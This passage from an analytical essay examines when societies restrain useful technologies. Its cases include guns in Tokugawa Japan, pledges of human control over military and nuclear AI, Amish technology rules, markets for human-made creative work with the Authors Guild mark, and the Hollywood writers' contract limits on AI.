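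Historians of Japan reject much of Perrin's account. Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun?*, sets out their evidence that ordinary people kept guns throughout the period, mainly for hunting and for protecting crops from animals. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, villagers had more than 1,000 guns, while the warriors had 200. On Shiiba mountain, 955 households owned 436 guns in 1745, and the number of guns had risen to 586 by 1836. Many of the weapons laws restricted who could carry swords in public, mainly to mark differences of rank.

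Production figures also conflict with Perrin's date. Gunsmiths in Sakai, another centre, made 3,883 guns in 1653, sixteen years after the Japanese had supposedly turned away from them. By about 1700 output had fallen to around 500 a year. Warriors also founded schools of marksmanship and wrote more than 200 scrolls on the subject, so they did not despise guns. But war between armies with guns largely disappeared, along with most of the effort to improve the weapons.

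The reason for that decline is still disputed. *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)* quotes Alexander Astroth, who argues that the shogunate deliberately ended gun manufacture and innovation, and that peace alone had not made guns irrelevant. The production figures show that manufacture never ended, but the shogunate could still have deliberately suppressed it. If peace made better guns pointless, the advantage premise no longer applied. If the shogunate suppressed them, the no-agreement premise was false within Japan, because a ruler could punish any lord who rearmed. Neither explanation involves admiration for the sword withstanding pressure from armed competitors.

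Enomoto also describes armed groups that avoided using guns on each other. During protests over taxes, villagers fired guns as signals but not at people. The central government generally forbade lords to shoot at protesters unless the protesters used guns first. A lord who broke this rule risked punishment and the loss of legitimacy among the people he governed. Both sides kept their weapons and the skill to use them, and each had reason to want the restraint to continue.

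Perry's arrival in 1853 exposed Japan to competitors whom the shogun could not control. The shogunate and the regional lords began buying modern rifles and artillery, and in 1868 an alliance of lords overthrew the shogunate. The warriors had kept up their marksmanship, but mostly with a kind of gun that European armies had abandoned long before.

### The wider record of restraint

Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, has compiled about 160 candidate cases in which people delayed, limited or abandoned a technology, though many still need further analysis. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Maas defines restraint as a decision to refrain indefinitely from developing a technology, or at least from deploying it. Tokugawa Japan is a poor example by this definition, since people went on using guns. Some technologies that states left unbuilt were strategically promising, and many people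 at the time thought their development was inevitable.

A list like this can show that restraint sometimes happens, but not how often. That would require counting the promising technologies that states could have declined but didn't. Some entries may also not be examples of restraint. If early electric cars lost to petrol cars because their batteries were poor, nobody gave up an advantage by choosing petrol.

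Gaps in the historical record could also hide restraint. In the essay *No True Scotland*, Maas describes wooden towers, 400 to 700 feet tall, that the Kushan empire built near modern Peshawar in the second century. Lightning burned them down, and nobody knows what they looked like. Societies that built in wood, or wrote little down, may look less capable than they were. Maas also points out that judging societies by whether they survived their rivals introduces survivorship bias, and that societies without central bureaucracies sometimes prospered beside empires or outlasted them. These cases count against a strict version of the selection premise, though most concern different ways of life rather than a deliberate decision to keep a skill.

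The treaty against anti-personnel landmines is a more recent test. Most of the world's states have joined it since 1997, but the United States, Russia and China have not. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia and had been bound by the treaty for more than a decade, announced that they were leaving because of the Russian threat. This is roughly what Milner and Solstad's theory would predict of states that feel less safe.

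### What governments have promised about military AI

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 bases policy on the advantage premise. It calls for an "AI-first" force. In it, Pete Hegseth, the head of the department, judges that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not reliably do what people intend. Promises to keep people in control coexist with this push for adoption and vary in legal force.

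| Text or decision | What it promises | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, 2023 version | Designers must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Binds the department, which can rewrite it |
| US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 | AI should not compromise the principle that nuclear use requires positive human action | A statement of policy in law, with no penalty attached |
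| US–China statement, November 2024 | Humans keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | A political declaration |
| UN conference on conventional weapons, November 2026 | More talks on autonomous weapons, until 2028 | No new limit on any weapon |

The directive requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but the deputy secretary can waive that review in cases of urgent military need. It does not ban these weapons or require a person to approve each attack. The laws of war also oblige commanders to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate harm, whether or not a machine selects the target.

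The UN talks concern weapons that can find and attack targets with little or no human oversight. *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the 128 countries in the convention will keep talking until 2028, after Russia blocked formal negotiations on a treaty. Reuters' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that around 100 countries backed the move towards regulation, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding measures. The convention works by consensus, so one country can block a rule that all the others want.

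AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that most states favoured a binding agreement and that the reluctant ones included countries that already have the technology. One would expect this if the weapons give their owners an advantage, because a ban would take that advantage away and benefit states without them. In 1995, the convention under which these talks are held banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, but armies lost little because they could keep lasers for aiming and measuring distance.

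None of the commitments in the table gives a rival a way to check compliance. Inspectors can count missiles, but a drone that needs a person's approval may look identical to one that doesn't, and its owner can change the software after the inspectors leave. Schelling's distinction between monitoring individual choices and monitoring totals applies here too, because states could agree more easily on how many drones each may have than on who makes the decisions when a drone attacks.

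### A human decision-maker and a competent one

Even perfect compliance with these promises would not prevent enfeeblement. Suppose an AI system produces a list of targets and an officer approves or rejects each one. The army could truthfully report that a human made every decision, but the officer can catch the system's mistakes only if they can judge the evidence without it. After several years of approving lists, an officer may have lost that ability, and one who has never compiled a list may never have gained it.

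Directive 3000.09 requires controls that trained operators can readily understand, as well as training in what the weapon can and cannot do. This should help operators recognise when the system is outside its limits. But the directive doesn't require armies to preserve the ability to select targets unaided.

The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov showed why competence matters. In September 1983 an early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Petrov reported it as a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve many more missiles. Ground radar had also not confirmed the launch, and he did not fully trust the new system. He was right, though he later said he had been only about half sure. An officer who had only ever confirmed the computer's conclusions would have had much less reason to doubt them.

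An army that wanted to preserve this kind of judgement would have to give officers regular practice without AI, much as the US Navy went back to teaching navigation by the stars. The practice would take time from other training, and rivals could not easily see whether it was happening. A state could therefore publicly maintain its promise of human control while its officers became less able to exercise it, and competition would push it in that direction.

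### Why nuclear weapons may be an exception

Keeping a person in control of a weapon can be a disadvantage in battle. If an enemy jams the radio link to a drone, a drone that needs its operator's approval becomes useless, but one that can choose its own target may still hit something. If it hits the wrong thing, much of the harm falls on people outside the state that sent it. Much like a firm in the layoff trap, that state gets the whole benefit of delegating, in this case a military advantage, but bears only part of the harm.

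A mistaken nuclear launch is different because the state that makes the mistake can expect retaliation. Suppose, using invented numbers, that automating the launch decision gains a state 1 by making retaliation more certain, but loses each side 3 by raising the risk of an accidental war. A state that automates is then 2 worse off, whatever its rival does. Both states therefore leave the decision to humans, even without an agreement. Each also wants the other to hold back, because it loses 3 if the other automates.

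The gain from speed is small here because a state with missile submarines hidden at sea can usually retaliate after an attack, so it does not need to decide within seconds. A state that fears losing its leaders or its missiles in a surprise attack has more to gain from automation. If that fear raises the gain from 1 to 4, automating leaves a state 1 better off whatever its rival does. Both then automate, and each ends up 2 worse off than if neither had. Nuclear launch is then a prisoner's dilemma like the two-firm game, and the states need an agreement they can enforce.

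In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, partly because its leaders feared that an American strike would kill them before they could order a response. By most accounts, the system could pass on the authority to launch if sensors detected nuclear explosions and contact with the leadership was lost, but officers in a bunker still had to take the final step. Even a government with a strong motive to automate apparently kept people in the process.

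This explains how President Biden and President Xi could agree in November 2024 on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Each was promising something probably already in his country's interest, so the statement is weak evidence that rivals can restrain each other when restraint means giving up an advantage. It could still reassure each side that the other is not preparing to automate, which matters if fear of a surprise attack makes automation attractive.

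Protecting launch forces may do more to keep the decision human than another declaration would, because it reduces the advantage of acting quickly, but it would not keep decision-makers competent. The 2024 statement covers only the decision, whereas the US Nuclear Posture Review of 2022 also promised to keep a human involved in all actions critical to informing the president's decision. This difference matters because a leader may have only minutes to act on a warning. If AI has assessed the sensor data and written the only summary, and nobody on duty could check its work, a president who reads the summary and orders a launch has still complied with the 2024 statement.

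## The Amish: refusal enforced by a community

The Tokugawa shoguns could limit guns partly because they confined foreign trade to a few channels. The Amish have no such barrier, and they trade every day with neighbours who use the technology they refuse. They are a Christian group whose ancestors came to North America from Switzerland, Germany and Alsace in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. They don't own cars or connect their homes to the electricity grid, and their schooling ends after eighth grade, at about 14. Competition from farmers with tractors has not eliminated them. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) puts their number at 421,200, up 32% since 2017.

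### How a congregation decides

Amish congregations call their rules the Ordnung, German for "order". The rules are mostly unwritten and differ among the 3,285 church districts, each with 20 to 40 households. Members affirm their district's rules twice a year, before communion, according to Elizabethtown College's *Regulations*. Every baptised man and woman has a vote. The historian Steven Nolt writes in *You hold the whole world in your hand* that a bishop can slow a change by delaying the vote, or allow it by ignoring what members are already doing.

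Existing rules often don't cover a new device, so some members start using it. The district may tolerate the experiment for months or years before it accepts the device or asks them to stop. Its decision depends more on how the device affects families and the congregation than on how much work it saves. An Amish publication quoted by Nolt says the car is "hardly wrong in itself", but that its free use sends family members off in all directions. Most districts therefore let members hire a driver but not own a car. Someone who has to arrange a driver travels less and still depends on another person. By the same reasoning, a shopkeeper may rent a building with electric lights but not install them at home.

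Most districts allow batteries but not grid power, because a house with a socket in every room is ready for any appliance. Inverters, which turn battery power into household current, raise the same worry because that current could also run a television, as the researcher Jameson Wetmore noted in a 2007 article summarised by Peaceful Societies. Amish workshops often get round the rule by replacing the electric motors in saws and drills with motors driven by compressed air or pressurised oil, which a diesel engine supplies.

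Nolt writes that the Amish see technology's main danger as making individuals independent of one another, so these rules have a different aim from Russell's ideal of personal competence. The Amish have no general objection to machines that do skilled work. Some use calculators and cash registers, and some larger businesses pay outsiders to run their payroll by computer. The Amish have kept many manual skills, but largely as a by-product of rules meant to keep people close together.

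### A century of decisions about the telephone

In the early 1900s, Amish households in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, installed telephones. They disconnected them in 1910, after gossip over the lines had caused a series of conflicts. The church also objected that callers lost the facial expressions and silences of face-to-face conversation. Humanist's *thoughtful deliberations on technology* reproduces an account in which the telephone was the main issue in a split that lost the church a fifth of its members, although the account dates the split to the 1920s.

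Telephones were still useful, so families began sharing booths at the ends of farm lanes. Business owners later moved phones closer to their shops. Some still advertise a "best time to call" of 6:30 to 7:00 in the morning, when they stand beside an outdoor phone.

Mobile phones reopened the question in the early 1990s, when Amish builders were working on new houses that had no phone lines yet. During and after the 2009 recession, more business owners argued that they needed phones to compete for customers. But by then phones could connect to the internet, which the Amish had long associated with television and worldliness. Some districts in Illinois, Indiana and Pennsylvania compromised by having members exchange their mobile phones for a wireless box with an ordinary cordless handset, which they can carry to a building site but cannot use for texts, video or browsing.

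Media researcher Lindsay Ems's *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over* describes a similar device, the black-box phone, in a settlement that sent out about 100 construction crews a day. The phone is deliberately bulky, the whole crew shares it, and everyone nearby can hear the calls. Schelling's distinction between helmets and vaccinations explains the design. Neighbours can see a car but not a phone in someone's pocket, and a phone the size of a toolbox is easier to police because they can see it too.

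### What rule-breakers lose

The Amish promise to obey the Ordnung at baptism, usually as young adults. If business owners buy a truck or sell goods on Sunday, church leaders visit them. A member who persists may face excommunication and shunning, in which other members refuse to eat with them and, in stricter groups, to do business with them. Like the herders of Törbel in Ostrom's study, the Amish watch one another and begin with mild penalties.

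The final penalty can ruin a business as well as a social life. *Amish enterprise* (Kraybill, Nolt and Wesner, 2010) reports that in one settlement 80% of the employees of Amish firms were Amish. About a third of all Amish firms sell mainly to Amish customers. An owner who loses the community's goodwill could therefore lose workers, customers and cheap loans together. This makes the Ordnung binding, and the accompanying praise is only part of why people comply.

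The church also limits how large a business may grow. Conservative groups frown on more than five or six employees, and more flexible groups consider more than 30 too many. Owners who refuse to shrink or sell may face excommunication. A firm that can't expand has less to gain from taking a rival's clients. This weakens the selection premise for competition among the Amish, but not for competition between them and outsiders.

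Enforcement is far from complete. Kraybill and his co-authors say that leaders usually look for a compromise before they expel an entrepreneur. Ems repeatedly met people who owned mobile phones although their church forbade it, including a minister with a Facebook account. She does not regard this as hypocrisy, because members discuss such choices with their families and churches, but it shows that forbidden devices can return through individual exceptions.

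Fear of punishment does not fully explain why Amish people stay. Someone who leaves before baptism has broken no vow and is usually not shunned, yet at least 85% of young people join the church. Many of them presumably believe in the life they choose. Leaving is also hard for a person with eight years of schooling whose relatives nearly all belong to the church.

### Computers and chatbots

Allen Hoover, an Old Order Mennonite, has sold computers to Amish and Mennonite businesses since 2004. His machines have word-processing, spreadsheet, accounting and design programs, but no internet, music or games. In The Inquirer's *This Plain businessman started a computer service for the Amish* (2026), he estimates that he sells 400 a year. Some communities banned the machines because they were too close to ordinary computers. More often, communities adopted them, wanted extra programs, built their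 own versions and "eventually drifted into the internet world". Hoover says it is getting harder to run a business without a connection, and he expects smartphones to cause a big split among the Lancaster Amish.

Some Amish business owners in Holmes County, Ohio, already use chatbots for emails, contracts and spreadsheets. One of them, Ian Wengerd, who has a metal-fabrication company with about 30 staff, says in *The Amish Are Embracing ChatGPT*, by Dupré, that if he had only a fax machine and voicemail, "I'd have to shut my doors." Wengerd, who lives under the Ordnung, is describing the selection premise, though he was speaking of digital technology in general.

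Few of his neighbours have done the same. Amish America's *1-800-CHATGPT* cites a local historian's estimate that fewer than half of the county's Amish are online, and that fewer than 10% of those have tried generative AI. That is fewer than 2,000 people in a settlement of about 40,000.

QOSHE's *Why the Amish Are Falling in Love With AI* (2026) recounts how Wengerd's cousin Daniel, a minister, helped his congregation decide to ban smartphones and social media but allow filtered internet access. These rules restrict devices and connections, but people can still use a chatbot because it needs neither a screen nor a special machine. Another relative, Lewis Wengerd, called ChatGPT from his flip phone to research an excavator when he had no computer at hand. A crew could do the same on a black-box phone.

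To restrict AI itself, a district would need rules about which tasks people may hand over, and these would be much harder to police than a ban on owning something. A district might not want such rules, since a chatbot that stays in the office and drafts invoices does little obvious harm to family life. But Kraybill and his co-authors found that new technology usually enters Amish life through businesses and then spreads to homes and farms. Daniel has already had ChatGPT write a Valentine's note to his wife, who noticed that it didn't sound like him.

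### Children instead of converts

Unlike Lambiotte's holdouts, who needed converts, the Amish grow with almost none. A study described in Amish America's *Study* counted 154 outsiders who joined in nearly a century, excluding people from closely related churches. The group grows because families average five or more children and most of the children stay.

Suppose every Amish couple has five children and 85% of them join the church and marry within it. Each couple is then replaced by 4.25 adults, so the group more than doubles in a generation. It would hold steady even if only 40% stayed. If couples had two children and 85% stayed, the group would shrink by 15% each generation. A self-reliance movement whose members had families of ordinary size would have to keep recruiting to maintain its size.

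Among the Amish, those who accept restraint have the larger families and pass on their attitude. This is the reverse of Hardin's argument that conscience eliminates itself because people who heed it have fewer children. Amish children also learn practical work from an early age, so they avoid the weeks of low earnings that led many of Lambiotte's holdouts to give up.

Strictness does not seem to drive young people away. *Amish Population Pyramids* (2022) compared three Holmes County affiliations and found age patterns that imply rapid growth in the two stricter groups and slower growth in the more accommodating New Order. Differences in family size could explain some of this gap.

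Taking wage jobs has not led the Amish to leave their church in large numbers either. *Key Decisions in the Lives of the Old Order Amish* (Greksa and Korbin, 2002) used a 1993 directory from Geauga, Ohio, where most men had become wage labourers. About 30% of the adult children born in 1928 had left the church, compared with 5% of those born in 1967. The youngest had had less time to leave, but most people decide by their early twenties, so this is unlikely to account for the whole decline.

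### From farms to workshops

Competition has nevertheless changed how the Amish earn a living. Before 1975 the great majority of households lived off small farms worked with horses. By 2009 more than half got their main income from other work. Kraybill and his co-authors say this happened because horse-powered farms could not compete with highly mechanised ones and young families could not afford land and equipment. The selection premise therefore largely held in farming. The Amish survived as a community by moving into trades where their restrictions were less of a disadvantage, such as furniture, construction and small-scale retail.

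Amish businesses are known for lasting. Williams (2010), in *Why Amish businesses don't fail*, reports that 95% stay open for at least five years, compared with just under half of new American businesses. The figure draws on the work of Kraybill, who found failure rates of 2.6% to 4.2% and, from interviews, rates well below 10% elsewhere.

The evidence behind these numbers is thin. *Amish enterprise* bases its estimate of less than 10% on data from one settlement and on interviews with accountants, lawyers and business leaders. The researchers spoke to 161 owners chosen through directories and referrals, which tend to miss people whose firms have closed. In *Sources of enterprise success in Amish communities* (2011), the same researchers acknowledge that their methods cannot track businesses over time. The comparison may also mix failures with closures. One owner shut a 15-employee factory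 so that his family could work together in a market shop. That would be a closure in American statistics on business survival, but an Amish accountant might not call it a failure.

Still, Amish firms have advantages. Relatives lend money at low interest and work for the business. Owners spend little on offices or advertising. The church helps with medical bills and families care for the old, so employers pay less for benefits. If a firm gets into financial trouble, three trustees from the church can take over its finances, which prevents some bankruptcies and reassures banks. Many customers also associate the Amish with handmade goods and will buy furniture from makers who have no website.

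Much of this support depends on the close community ties that the technology rules protect. A firm that refused computers but copied nothing else from the Amish would face the disadvantages without getting the cheap loans or the loyal staff.

### Exemptions that a new movement could not get

American law makes this way of life easier. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the Supreme Court held that Wisconsin could not force Amish parents to send their children to school beyond eighth grade. Congress exempted self-employed Amish people from Social Security, the national pension system, in 1965, and extended the exemption to Amish employees of Amish employers in 1988. When employer and employee both qualify, together they avoid payroll taxes of 15.3%, or $6,120 on a wage of $40,000. In return they give up the benefits, and their community pays to look after them.

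A movement of the kind Russell wants would probably get neither exemption. The Court relied on the faith of the Amish and their record of nearly three centuries, and said that a way of life based on "purely secular considerations" would not qualify. The Social Security exemption is open only to religious groups that have existed since 1950 and provide for their own dependants.

The Amish also rely on institutions they don't staff. They go to hospitals, although nobody with only an Amish education could become a doctor. They reject lawsuits but hire lawyers to draft contracts and help collect debts. They refuse military service in a country with a very large army. Factories run by other people make the diesel engines and saws that Amish mechanics convert.

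A whole society could not live by these rules without giving up modern medicine and its means of defence, and it would have no outside customers for its furniture. It could perhaps borrow the procedure of trying a technology for a time, watching how it affects people and then voting on whether to keep it. Ems thinks others can learn from this collective approach but cannot copy it in full. A district of 30 households can talk a question through and notice who breaks the rule, while a city would need inspectors to enforce it.

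In a long power failure, the Amish would cope better than most of their neighbours, at least until the diesel and propane ran out. Some also serve in volunteer fire companies. Amish America reports that Amish crews have been rebuilding homes in North Carolina since Hurricane Helene in 2024, although they need outsiders to drive them there. But only about one in 800 people in the United States is Amish, and their skills are in building, farming and repair. If hospitals or air traffic controllers lost the AI systems they had come to depend on, they would need people who had kept practising that work without AI.

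## Human-made work as a market, and the Hollywood writers' contract

Some people who buy Amish furniture pay extra because a person made it by hand. Where enough buyers feel this way, the advantage premise fails, because delegating the work would remove what they are paying extra for. But the premium has to cover the extra labour. An illustrator who spends two days on a picture needs customers who will pay about two days' wages more than they would for an AI-generated one.

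### What buyers say and what they pay

In the survey reported in *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work than for AI-generated work. People have nothing at stake when they answer a survey, so experiments in which they do are better evidence.

Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, had 654 Americans read a short story that broke off midway. The AI model GPT-4 had written it in the style of the author Jason Brown. The researchers told half of the participants this, while the other half believed Brown had written it. Participants then said how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up, or how many minutes of typing they would do, to read the rest. As in the study of students who used TikTok, a randomly drawn price encouraged honest answers.

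The AI label lowered ratings of the story by 0.28 standard deviations, but it had almost no effect on what people would pay. The two groups spent about the same time reading, and their average offers, around 18 cents, differed by only 0.2 cents. Of all participants, 36.6% said they would pay more for human writing. Among these people, the label lowered ratings by half a standard deviation but did not change their offers.

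This result may not hold in a bookshop. Participants were already partway through the story and may have wanted to know how it ended, whoever wrote it, while a bookshop customer who dislikes AI might never start it. The sums were also tiny. Nobody else saw the choice, whereas some people buy human-made things partly so that others will notice.

Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement (2026), in *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI*, found in one study that labelling electronic dance music as AI-generated did not lower people's opinion of it. In another, which also included pop, listeners liked the AI songs better than the human ones, but telling them that AI had made a song reduced their willingness to pay for it, mainly among pop listeners. A premium for human-made music may therefore depend on the genre.

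The largest effect comes from Kickstarter, a website where people pledge money to proposed projects. In August 2023 it began requiring creators to disclose how they used AI. Wang and Liang (2026), in *How to Disclose?*, compared 35,832 projects from before and after the change. Relative to other projects, AI-related projects raised 39.8% less money and attracted 23.9% fewer backers after the change. They had been raising about 25% more than comparable projects, and afterwards they raised about 25% less.

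These backers were spending their own money, but the study is weaker evidence of a taste for human work than it looks. Wang and Liang counted a project as AI-related if its title or description contained a term such as "machine learning" or "ChatGPT". That rule would include a gadget with AI inside it, and backers could already see the connection to AI before the policy began. The search terms flagged 15% of all projects, but only 6% of those after the policy began carried a disclosure. Some of the fall may therefore reflect growing weariness with AI products.

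Wang and Liang's follow-up experiments suggest that heavy use of AI also put people off by making them doubt the creator's competence. Like the supervisors who distrusted AI users, they were judging the person as well as the product. A premium based on that doubt could disappear once AI users had a record of delivering what they promised.

Steam, an online shop for computer games, has required developers to disclose AI use since January 2024. *Association between Player Perception and AI Disclosure on Steam* (2026) found more complaints about AI in negative reviews of games with a disclosure than in those of comparable games without one. But Steam accepts reviews only from people who have the game, so the complaints don't show how many people decided against buying a game because of its disclosure.

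### When buyers cannot tell

All these premiums depend on buyers knowing who did the work, and buyers are bad at guessing. *Valuing AI Art* (2026), a plan for auctions of human and AI art, cites an earlier test in which people estimated the chance that a person had made each image. Their estimates were off by 43.5 percentage points on average, compared with 50 for someone who answered 50% every time. According to *Beauty Is Human* (2026), people who love an AI-generated picture tend to think a human made it. An unlabelled AI picture could therefore sell at the human premium even if no one lied about its origin.

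Suppose a human-written book costs 8 a copy to produce and an AI-written one costs 2. Buyers will pay 10 for a book they believe a person wrote and 4 for one they believe AI wrote. With honest labels, both kinds of seller make 2 a copy. A seller who labels an AI-written book "human-made" makes 8.

Buyers eventually learn that some labels are false, but they can't tell which. They then pay between 4 and 10, depending on the share of false labels.

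| Share of "human-made" books that AI wrote | Price | Profit per copy for a human author | Profit per copy for a false seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| A quarter | 8.50 | 0.50 | 6.50 |
| A third | 8 | 0 | 6 |
| Half | 7 | −1 | 5 |

Once more than a third of the labels are false, honest authors lose money on every copy. As they leave, the share of false labels rises and the price falls further. The label eventually becomes worthless, even though buyers in this example still want human-made books. The economist George Akerlof described this process in 1970, using the market for used cars.

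A large enough penalty can prevent this. When nearly all labels are honest, a seller gains 6 per copy by lying. If inspectors catch one in twenty sellers who lie, the penalty has to exceed 120 per copy.

Customers can see that a person did the work when they watch it being done, as at a concert or a potter's stall. Chess tournaments preserve human play by banning help from engines, which are programs that beat every human player. Organisers can enforce the ban because the players sit in front of them. A novelist works alone, so the buyer sees only the finished text and can't observe whether a person wrote it.

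### The Human Authored mark

In January 2025 the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, introduced a certification mark for books, the words "Human Authored" in a circle around a human silhouette. According to the Guild's *Human Authored FAQ*, a person must have written all but a trivial amount of the text. Authors may use a spelling and grammar checker that corrects individual words, and may have AI compile the index or suggest a title, but they may not have it rewrite whole sentences. They also may not put the mark on an AI-generated cover.

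The limits on using AI to plan a book were harder to define. The original terms allowed AI for "researching, brainstorming, outlining", and authors objected that this could cover much of the creative work. The Authors Guild then removed "brainstorming" and "outlining", according to its *Clarifications Regarding the Human Authored Certification Terms*. It now accepts AI help with an outline only at a very high level, and considers AI-developed characters and plots to be against the spirit of the mark. But the formal definition still covers only the text, so an author who let a chatbot devise the plot but personally wrote every sentence could meet it while losing practice at constructing a story.

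Authors certify their own work by signing a licence agreement. The Guild doesn't read the books to check them, and says it knows of no truly reliable test for AI-generated text. It does verify authors' identities, normally limits each author to ten titles a year, and lists certified books in a public database. These measures make it easier to find someone who certifies a book falsely, and stop one person from certifying hundreds of AI books at once.

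An author who certifies an AI-written book breaches the licence, infringes the Guild's trademark, and may also defraud readers. The Guild can ask shops to remove the book and can sue for damages. The Guild says the risks of false certification will "most certainly" outweigh any benefit, but that depends on how often it catches people. Its best evidence would probably come from a former collaborator, or from drafts and chatbot records that a court ordered the author to hand over.

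Enforcement also costs money. The Authors Guild expects to employ at least one person to look for misuse of its mark, and says its costs could easily reach six figures. Members pay nothing for the mark and others pay $10 a title, so raising $100,000 would take 10,000 paid registrations. By March 2026, when the Guild opened the scheme to non-members, about 3,000 authors had certified 5,000 titles, according to Literary Hub's *The Authors Guild is allowing more writers to certify their books* (2026). That is less than 1% of the number of books published in the United States each year. These figures reflect authors' interest in the mark, and readers may care about it more or less.

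### How much work the premium protects

Early evidence on demand is discouraging for people who sell routine creative work. In January 2024 the Society of Authors, a British trade union, surveyed its members. Of those who replied, 26% of illustrators and 36% of translators said they had already lost work to generative AI. People with a grievance are more likely to answer such a survey, and respondents may be wrong about why they lost work.

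*Who Is AI Replacing?*, by Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, used job advertisements on a large freelancing website instead. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release in late 2022, advertisements for writing and coding fell by 21% relative to those for work that is harder to automate. Advertisements for image creation fell by 17% after image generators appeared. The writing and coding jobs that remained were more complex and better paid. This fits the weak version of the argument, in which skill survives in a small part of the market. A client who wants a cheap product description probably doesn't care who wrote it, and neither study measured what share of buyers pay extra for human work.

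Some markets also give buyers no way to pay a premium. A streaming subscriber who prefers human music pays the same fee as everyone else. Streaming services brought in 69% of the world's recorded-music revenue in 2024. The services pay artists and labels according to their share of all streams, as Friedrichsen and colleagues explain. Suppose human musicians have 100 streams and divide $100. If AI songs add 25 streams without attracting new subscribers, the human musicians get $80, although people listen to them as much as before. In Lambiotte's model, crowding lowers only what AI users earn, but on streaming services a large number of AI songs lowers what everyone earns.

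### What the studios agreed to

After a 148-day strike in 2023, the Writers Guild of America (WGA), the union of American screenwriters, won limits on AI in the contract that sets its members' minimum pay. The union therefore doesn't rely on viewers to prefer human writing. *What the 2023 Hollywood Writers' Agreement Says About the Use of AI* (2023) reprints the relevant part of the contract, Article 72.

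A studio may not require a writer to use a program such as ChatGPT to write a script. It may require programs that don't write, such as one that checks for plagiarism. Writers may choose to use AI if the studio consents and they follow its policies. If the studio gives a writer unpublished AI-generated material to work from, it must disclose where the material came from.

The rules on pay do more to change a studio's incentives. Writers normally earn less for rewriting an existing script than for creating a new one. Suppose, with invented figures, that an original screenplay costs 100 and a rewrite costs 35. Without the contract, a studio could generate a first draft for almost nothing, hire a writer to "rewrite" it and save 65. The studio can still generate drafts under the contract, but Article 72 doesn't count them as existing material, so the writer earns the full 100 and keeps the right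 to be credited as the first author.

If only one studio had accepted this rule, it would have paid 65 more per script than its rivals, much like the lone holdout in the two-firm game. But the WGA negotiates with an alliance that represents the big studios together. Its list of companies bound by the 2026 agreement has more than 200 names, including units of Amazon, Apple and Paramount (WGA, 2026). A studio that follows the rule therefore doesn't have to worry that another company on the list will save money by ignoring it.

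The studios could not safely have made this bargain without the union. American competition law would probably treat a joint decision about writers' fees as price-fixing, but it exempts agreements that employers reach through collective bargaining. Unlike the five firms in the layoff trap, the union also has a reason to enforce the agreement. Its members see the material studios give them, and the union asks them to report any AI they encounter at work. If it cannot settle a dispute with a studio, it can take the case to an arbitrator from a list both sides have agreed on. Article 72 sets no fine of its own, so a studio that cheated might owe little more than the fee it had tried to avoid.

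### What changed in 2026

Fortune (2026) reported that the two sides reached a new agreement in April 2026 after about three weeks of talks. The agreement runs until May 2030 and keeps all the earlier AI terms. The main addition is that a studio must notify the guild if it sells an outside company a licence to train a publicly available commercial AI system on members' scripts. The guild can then ask for a meeting to discuss the licence, including "remuneration, if any".

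This right is weak. Italy Meets Hollywood's *The New Four-Year Agreement Between Hollywood Writers and Studios* (2026) notes that the studios did not agree to pay writers for the use of their scripts in AI training, and that the deal does not forbid such use. The wording also appears not to cover a studio that trains its own model. Scripts could therefore help build systems that later compete with the writers. The studios gave way on how they commission scripts, where every rival would bear the same cost, but kept control of a possible new source of income.

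Other parts of the contract may matter as much for skill as the AI clauses. The 2023 deal set minimum numbers of writers for teams developing television series, and the new deal keeps those numbers although the studios wanted to relax them. Without a minimum, a studio could follow every rule about AI and still hire fewer writers. The companies will also pay $275,000 a year for a programme that teaches television writers to run a series. The sum is tiny for the industry, but because the companies share the cost, none of them gains by leaving the training to its competitors.

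### Where the contract stops

Article 72 protects writers' pay and bars studios from requiring them to use AI, but it doesn't require them to write unaided. If a writer uses AI with the studio's consent, the result counts as the writer's own work and earns the full fee. Writers still compete with each other for jobs, and one who drafts with AI may deliver sooner, so the others remain under pressure to use it too. A writer could also use AI secretly, and the studio would have as much trouble detecting it as the Authors Guild has.

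The contract also covers only part of the industry. Akin's *AI Concerns of WGA and SAG-AFTRA* notes that the terms apply to projects for which a producer hires a guild writer under the agreement. They don't bind a non-union producer, a foreign company that writes its scripts abroad, or someone making videos at home for YouTube. If AI-written programmes become good enough to attract large audiences, these competitors can make them cheaply and take viewers from the studios. The studios would then share an interest in weakening the terms.

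Article 72 also does not expressly forbid a studio to film a script that no person worked on. US copyright law discourages this because it does not protect text that AI generated by itself, so the studio would have difficulty stopping others from copying the script. Unlike the contract, copyright law also applies to American producers who employ no union members. But a producer can easily avoid the problem by hiring someone to rewrite the AI draft and claiming copyright in that person's contribution.

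The guild's power depends on its ability to strike, and a strike works only if the studios need the writers. The WGA reports that an industry contraction has reduced the number of writing jobs, though it does not name AI as the cause. By the time the contract expires in 2030, studios may be able to produce acceptable scripts with AI during a strike, which would make the contract's AI protections hardest to renew when writers most needed them.

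## Skills kept in reserve: naval navigation and hand flying

A studio that came to rely on AI for its scripts would need writers again if the system failed or a court barred its use. Keeping skills in reserve protects against such events, but practice takes time and money every year, whether or not the skills are needed.

### What a reserve is worth

A reserve is worth keeping if its yearly cost is less than the loss it would prevent in a failure, multiplied by the chance of that failure each year. Suppose a company's AI system has a 2% chance of failing badly each year, and skilled staff could prevent $200 million of damage if it did. The reserve is worth 2% of $200 million, or $4 million a year.

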